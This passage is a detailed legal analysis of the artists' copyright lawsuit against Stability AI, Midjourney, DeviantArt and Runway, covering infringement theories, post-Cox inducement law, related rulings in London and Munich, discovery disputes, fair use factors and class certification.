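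Several companies argued that the artists should be able to identify where the open-source code contains the copies. Orrick accepted the artists' reply that parts of the products, including some files of weights, are not public. The better answer is probably that the code wouldn't help, because it specifies how the computer uses the weights. Anything memorized would be spread across the weights themselves, and nobody can find an image by reading those numbers.

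The companies also cited *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, in which authors sued over Meta's LLaMA language models. In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria had dismissed the claim that the models were derivative works, because nobody could understand them as a recasting or adaptation of the authors' books. Orrick called the image generators "materially different". He gave little explanation, and language models can memorize too. A more convincing distinction is that the artists' pleadings had research and a chief executive's boast to support the claim that the model contained their works. Orrick said he did not need to decide whether the model could be a derivative work, since the claims could go ahead without that decision.

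The claim against DeviantArt was the hardest for the artists to support because they had no examples of DreamUp producing anything like their work. Orrick let it proceed based on their allegations about Stable Diffusion in general. He acknowledged that differences between version 1.4 and other versions might matter, but left that question for summary judgment, along with whether the artists must choose between their overlapping theories.

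### Induced infringement after Cox

The artists accuse Stability and Runway of inducing infringement by giving Stable Diffusion away. In one version of this claim, the model is itself a copy of the artists' work, so everyone who downloads it infringes. In the other, users infringe by generating pictures that copy the artists' work.

Stability AI argued that the first was the distribution theory under another name, and that the second failed because it had never encouraged anyone to infringe. It relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling on video recorders, under which a court cannot infer wrongful intent just because someone sells a product with substantial lawful uses. The artists did not dispute that Stable Diffusion has such uses. Orrick answered that a video recorder is different from a product that is allegedly built on copyrighted works and necessarily draws on them whenever it runs.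 He found that this allegation, together with Mostaque's remark and the extraction research, made it plausible that Stability had designed the product to facilitate infringement. Stability calls the reproduced images a glitch. For the claim against Runway, Orrick relied on the company's alleged knowledge of how the model worked and its efforts to get people to download it.

The US Supreme Court made the test stricter in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), in which record companies had tried to hold an internet provider responsible for its customers' piracy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the Court held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider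 induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a tailored service as one with no substantial non-infringing uses.

The artists pleaded inducement, so *Cox* does not defeat the claim outright. But the reasoning about what Runway knew looks vulnerable, and the claim now depends even more on the model theory. If the weights are an infringing copy, encouraging people to download them comes close to encouraging infringement. Otherwise, the artists must show that users made infringing pictures and that Stability and Runway wanted them to, and one remark by Mostaque is weak evidence for that.

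Other AI companies have been quick to use the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*. In July 2026, Midjourney followed OpenAI's successful example and asked a Los Angeles judge to reject Disney's contributory infringement claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) describes Midjourney's argument that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material. Stability and Runway do not appear to have made a similar motion in *Andersen* yet, but they probably will.

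### London, Munich and the US Copyright Office

The High Court in London has considered whether Stable Diffusion itself is an infringing copy. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability there but, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains, dropped its training claims because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still claimed that Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim on 4 November 2025. According to the law firm CMS, she ruled that an AI model can count as an "article" under the relevant law, but that Stable Diffusion did not embody infringing copies of Getty's works.

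This result is good for Stability but less useful in the San Francisco case, where the artists need to find their images in the weights. Getty's case did not depend on finding its photographs there because, as Tobitt (2025) reported, Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. Popple and Acton (2026) note that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this claim. Getty was due to argue it in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

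A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters in Germany. OpenAI's language models had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models stored no particular training data and only reflected what they had learned from the whole set. The court held that the models contained the lyrics and that this was itself copying, even if the words existed there only as probabilities. The ruling concerns text and German law, but it supports the artists' answer to the companies' main technical objection. However, the artists have yet to show publicly that a model can reproduce one of their pictures, as GEMA did with its members' lyrics.

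The US Copyright Office took a similar approach in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on AI training. It concluded that copying a model's weights may infringe if the model has memorized substantial protected expression from the work in question, even if the person copying them took no part in the training. Orrick does not have to follow the report. If he does, DeviantArt could be liable for copying Stable Diffusion 1.4, but Andersen would have to show that the model had memorized her comics, and the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz would not be enough to show that.

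## Fair use, the class and where the case stands

The lawsuit has reached the expert stage. On 28 September 2026 Judge Orrick gave the artists more time, over Stability's opposition, and set these dates:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Opening expert reports | 8 December 2026 |
| Responsive expert reports | 25 January 2027 |
| Reply reports | 11 March 2027 |
| End of expert discovery | 12 April 2027 |
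| Motions for summary judgment and class certification | 17 June 2027 |
| Oppositions | 29 July 2027 |
| Replies | 3 September 2027 |
| Hearing on both motions | 29 September 2027 |

There is no trial date, although Orrick once scheduled a jury trial for April 2027. In February 2026 he moved the hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. According to PayAuthors, he wrote in September, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." On 6 October he denied a request from both sides for more time on contention interrogatories, the written questions each side must answer about the basis for its claims.

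### Disputes over evidence

The artists lost the most important discovery dispute, which was over their choice of Ben Zhao as an expert. Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, leads the project behind Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that alter digital art to protect it from AI models. Glaze makes subtle changes that stop a model from accurately imitating the artist's style. If a model trains on enough images altered with Nightshade, it starts to generate the wrong things, so a user who asks for a cow might get a leather purse.

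The companies did not want Zhao to see their source code or other highly confidential material. They said his tools sabotage the training of models like theirs and that he could use what he learned to do more damage. The artists answered that Zhao is a grant-funded academic who does not compete for the companies' customers, and that the material would not help him improve his tools. They added that the tools harm only companies that take art without permission, and that few independent researchers know the field as well as he does.

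Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the companies in *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She held that Zhao was in "functional competition" with them because he makes their products less reliable. She accepted that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished, but Zhao had not agreed to stop developing similar tools during the lawsuit, and she thought he might unintentionally use confidential information. She also thought the artists could find another expert, since one of Zhao's former students was already an expert in a copyright case against Google.

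Orrick upheld the magistrate judge's decision in the *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), though he acknowledged that no earlier case addressed quite this situation. Zhao may still testify, but without seeing the highly confidential material. The restriction probably matters more for Midjourney, which doesn't release its models, than for Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download several versions of it and test what they reproduce.

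The artists then struggled to replace him. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* of January 2026, they said they wanted more time partly because it was hard to find a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify. The companies replied that any delay was the artists' own fault.

The two sides also disagreed about Stability's training data, 100 terabytes that the company had handed over as more than 260,000 files with no index. The artists asked for the "roadmap" Stability uses to navigate the files, and for documents showing which files went into which model. Stability said it had supplied the data as it normally keeps it, and that the artists' existing discovery requests did not cover a roadmap or those documents.

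Film studios suing Midjourney have obtained much more. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an agreed procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. Cisneros denied the artists Midjourney's non-LAION data in 2025, but that was before they broadened their complaint.

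Two other orders concern money. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen's discovery request* (2026) reproduces an order requiring Stability to identify its enterprise customers by 15 April 2026. In November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Cisneros ordered the artists to list all their art income from 2020 through 2025 by source, but did not require them to hand over tax returns. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, so the figures will show what each artist earned before and after its release, which could be important evidence on fair use.

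### Two rulings about books

Orrick will probably start with two fair use rulings that other judges on his court issued in June 2025. The rulings concern language models and do not bind him. The law-firm analysis *Growing Momentum for AI's Fair Use Defense* compares them in detail.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the books Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. The company had bought and scanned some and downloaded others from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup treated training and building a permanent library as separate uses. He held that training was fair use, and so was scanning purchased books for the library. He ruled that keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, calling it "inherently, irredeemably infringing". Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

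Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*. Meta had downloaded the plaintiffs' books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training and ruled for Meta. But he said the plaintiffs had left him "no choice" by offering so little evidence of harm to their market, and he expected other plaintiffs to do better.

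### How the four factors apply to pictures

Neither side in *Andersen* has to file its fair use motion until June 2027, but their main arguments are already fairly clear. Three of the four defendants also argued fair use in October 2026, in a lawsuit by EVOX Productions, which photographs cars.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. The companies argue that people look at Ortiz's drawing for what it expresses, while a developer uses it, along with a vast number of other pictures, to teach a model how words relate to visual features. The model can then make pictures that nobody has made before. Alsup called the training of language models "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose, and Chhabria thought the point beyond dispute.

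The artists' best answer is that customers can use a generated picture for the same purpose as an artist's work. Someone who needs a book cover, for example, can commission Brom or use Midjourney. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a commercial use is less likely to be fair if it shares the original's purpose, even if it adds something new. The artists' lawyers at the Saveri Law Firm also complain in *About the Case* that DreamStudio and similar products charge for each picture and pay the artists nothing. These are serious arguments, but Alsup and Chhabria both ruled after *Warhol*, about models that can write the same kinds of things as the authors who sued. The companies probably have the advantage on this factor.

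The artists should win the second factor, the nature of the work, because their pictures are highly expressive. The companies could argue that they wanted only statistical patterns, but Chhabria rejected that argument from Meta because the patterns come from the authors' expression. Still, he and Alsup gave this factor little weight.

The third factor is how much of the work the defendant took. The artists can argue that the companies copied entire pictures. The companies can respond that a model can't learn much from a small part of a picture, and that the relevant amount is how much of the work the public gets to see. Both judges accepted the equivalent argument about books.

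In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), Cisneros similarly expected this factor to depend on how much of a registered artwork appears in Midjourney's output. The artists had feared that Midjourney would defend the copying by saying their work was a tiny part of its training data. She said this share is irrelevant because the law compares what the defendant took with the whole of the artist's work. That removes one possible defense, but it also means the artists need outputs that reproduce their pictures, and they have shown none publicly so far.

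The artists could also ask why the companies needed their pictures at all. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that music publishers are making this argument against Anthropic, contending that the company undermines its fair use defence by saying it has no particular need for their lyrics. Alsup answered this argument in *Bartz*, reasoning that if training requires an enormous number of works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using the next.

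The artists have their best chance on the fourth factor, harm to the market. They argue that customers can generate pictures in Rutkowski's style instead of hiring him. The companies can reply that these pictures don't copy any particular painting of his, and that copyright has never protected artists from competitors who work in the same style.

Alsup would side with the companies. He compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing works. Chhabria thought the analogy was poor because no student can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

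Chhabria considered three kinds of harm. The first was that a model might reproduce the books, but Llama did not output any meaningful portion of them. The second was the loss of licence fees for training, which he rejected as circular, because a copyright owner can always say that a fair user should have paid. He took the third much more seriously. This was "market dilution", the harm from a flood of new works that don't copy any particular author but compete with human ones. He thought it might not destroy Agatha Christie's sales but might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting started. In his view, "market dilution will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor".

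Illustrators seem better placed than novelists to prove market harm. Many of them sell single pictures on commission, and a generator can produce one in seconds. But they have to show harm from training on their own work. If Stable Diffusion had never been trained on Kaye's comics, it could still produce plenty of cheap comics, and Kaye might have lost much of the same business. Prompts that name an artist are more useful evidence, because a model can hardly imitate Kaye on request unless it was trained on Kaye's work or copies of it. The income figures might also help, although a fall after 2022 could have other causes, and steady or rising income would make it easy for the companies to argue that there was no harm.

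Neither ruling deals with pictures scraped from the open web. Ortiz posted her drawing publicly on her own site, so a company that downloaded it from there did not use a pirated copy in Alsup's sense. But Alsup approved of Anthropic's scanned library partly because the company had bought the books, and the artists say nobody paid for their pictures. They could therefore argue that keeping a scraped collection is a separate use that needs its own justification, and Runway still had 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data to hand over years after training version 1.5. That argument would be harder under Chhabria's approach, because he judged the copying by its eventual purpose.

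### Concord and Ross

The next fair use ruling from Orrick's court may come in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the lyrics case before Judge Eumi Lee. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) sets out Anthropic's position that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics Claude outputs. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, Lee called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She does not appear to have ruled yet. Her decision could be more relevant to *Andersen* than the rulings in the book cases, because the publishers are relying on outputs as well as training.

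The artists can also cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which Ross used material from the Westlaw legal database to build a competing search tool. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in Delaware, rejected Ross's fair use defence. The ruling supports the artists' point about competition, but Bibas stressed that the tool was not generative AI. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, whose decisions do not bind courts in California.

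### The proposed classes

If the artists defeat the fair use defence, the size of the case will depend on whether Orrick certifies a class. His August 2024 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists six proposed classes and subclasses. The third amended complaint added more, as MLex reported, so these definitions may have changed:

| Proposed class | Who would belong |
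|---|---|
| Injunctive relief | US owners of copyright in any work used to train the companies' image products |
| Damages | The same people |
| LAION-5B subclass | US owners of a registered copyright in a LAION-5B work used in training |
| LAION-400M subclass | US owners of a registered copyright in a LAION-400M work used in training |
| DeviantArt subclass | Members of the damages class who had accounts on DeviantArt and posted the work there |
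| Midjourney named artists | People on Midjourney's list of artists whose names users typed in prompts |

Here "US" means nationals or residents of the United States, so Rutkowski, who is from Poland, seems to fit only the last one.

To certify a class for damages, Orrick must find that common questions outweigh individual ones. The artists argue that they do, because each company copied everyone's pictures in the same way and the fair use defence applies to all of them. The companies answer that individual questions would dominate the case.

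One such question is registration, because the broad damages class includes people who never registered anything and so generally can't sue over US works. The LAION subclasses avoid that problem, but Midjourney has already challenged several of the named artists' registrations, and it could do the same to thousands of others. The Copyright Act generally sets minimum damages of $750 per work, with no need to prove a loss, but usually only for works registered before the infringement began. Artists who registered later would each have to prove what they lost.

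It will also be hard to prove which pictures the companies used. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* notes that in *Bartz*, Alsup certified a class of authors whose books were in two pirate libraries. Books usually carry a title and an author's name, but LAION's captions may not mention the artist, and a picture may have disappeared from the web before a company tried to download it. A picture in LAION-5B was also not necessarily used to train a particular model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on about 160 million images, less than 3% of the number of rows in the full dataset. An index to Stability's files would help, and the artists can fairly argue that the company should not benefit from keeping poor records.

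The theory that the model itself contains copies of the artists' work is a poor fit for a class action. Researchers have found that memorization is rare and uneven, so a model might contain one artist's picture and not another's. The trade dress claim may be an even poorer fit, since each artist has to prove that their own look is distinctive and that customers are likely to be confused.

The training theory is easier to decide for the whole class at once than market harm is. The artists' most persuasive evidence of market harm is that customers can replace a particular artist by typing a name. That happens to Rutkowski far more than to someone who posted a few holiday photographs, so the stronger this evidence is, the more individual the harm looks. A theory that cheap pictures are flooding the market would suit a class better, but the artists would have to show that this harms photographers,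 cartoonists and fantasy painters in much the same way.

The test for certifying the injunctive class is easier. The artists must show that the companies treated its members alike, but not that common questions predominate. Orrick could therefore certify that class and refuse the others, which would let the artists seek a court order for the whole class but damages only for themselves.

The order in which Orrick decides the motions on fair use and class certification also affects which artists are bound by the result. Chhabria ruled on fair use in *Kadrey* before considering a class, so Meta's victory bound only the authors named in the suit. If Orrick does the same and the companies win, other artists can still sue them. If he certifies a class first, the fair use ruling will bind every member who stays in it.

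### Getty and EVOX

Companies that own large picture collections can sue without a class. Getty Images has sued Stability in California as well as in London, accusing it of copying more than 12 million photographs to train its models. Judge Trina Thompson let most of the California case proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). She dismissed one of the seven counts, according to Law360's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd. et al*. Getty also has trademark claims over generated pictures that contain garbled versions of its mark.

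EVOX is suing Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over about 104,000 car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that those three companies asked the court to dismiss the case on 12 October 2026. They argue that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look". Judges rarely decide fair use this early because it usually depends on evidence. If this judge does, the artists could have a fair use ruling on training image generators well before their own hearing.
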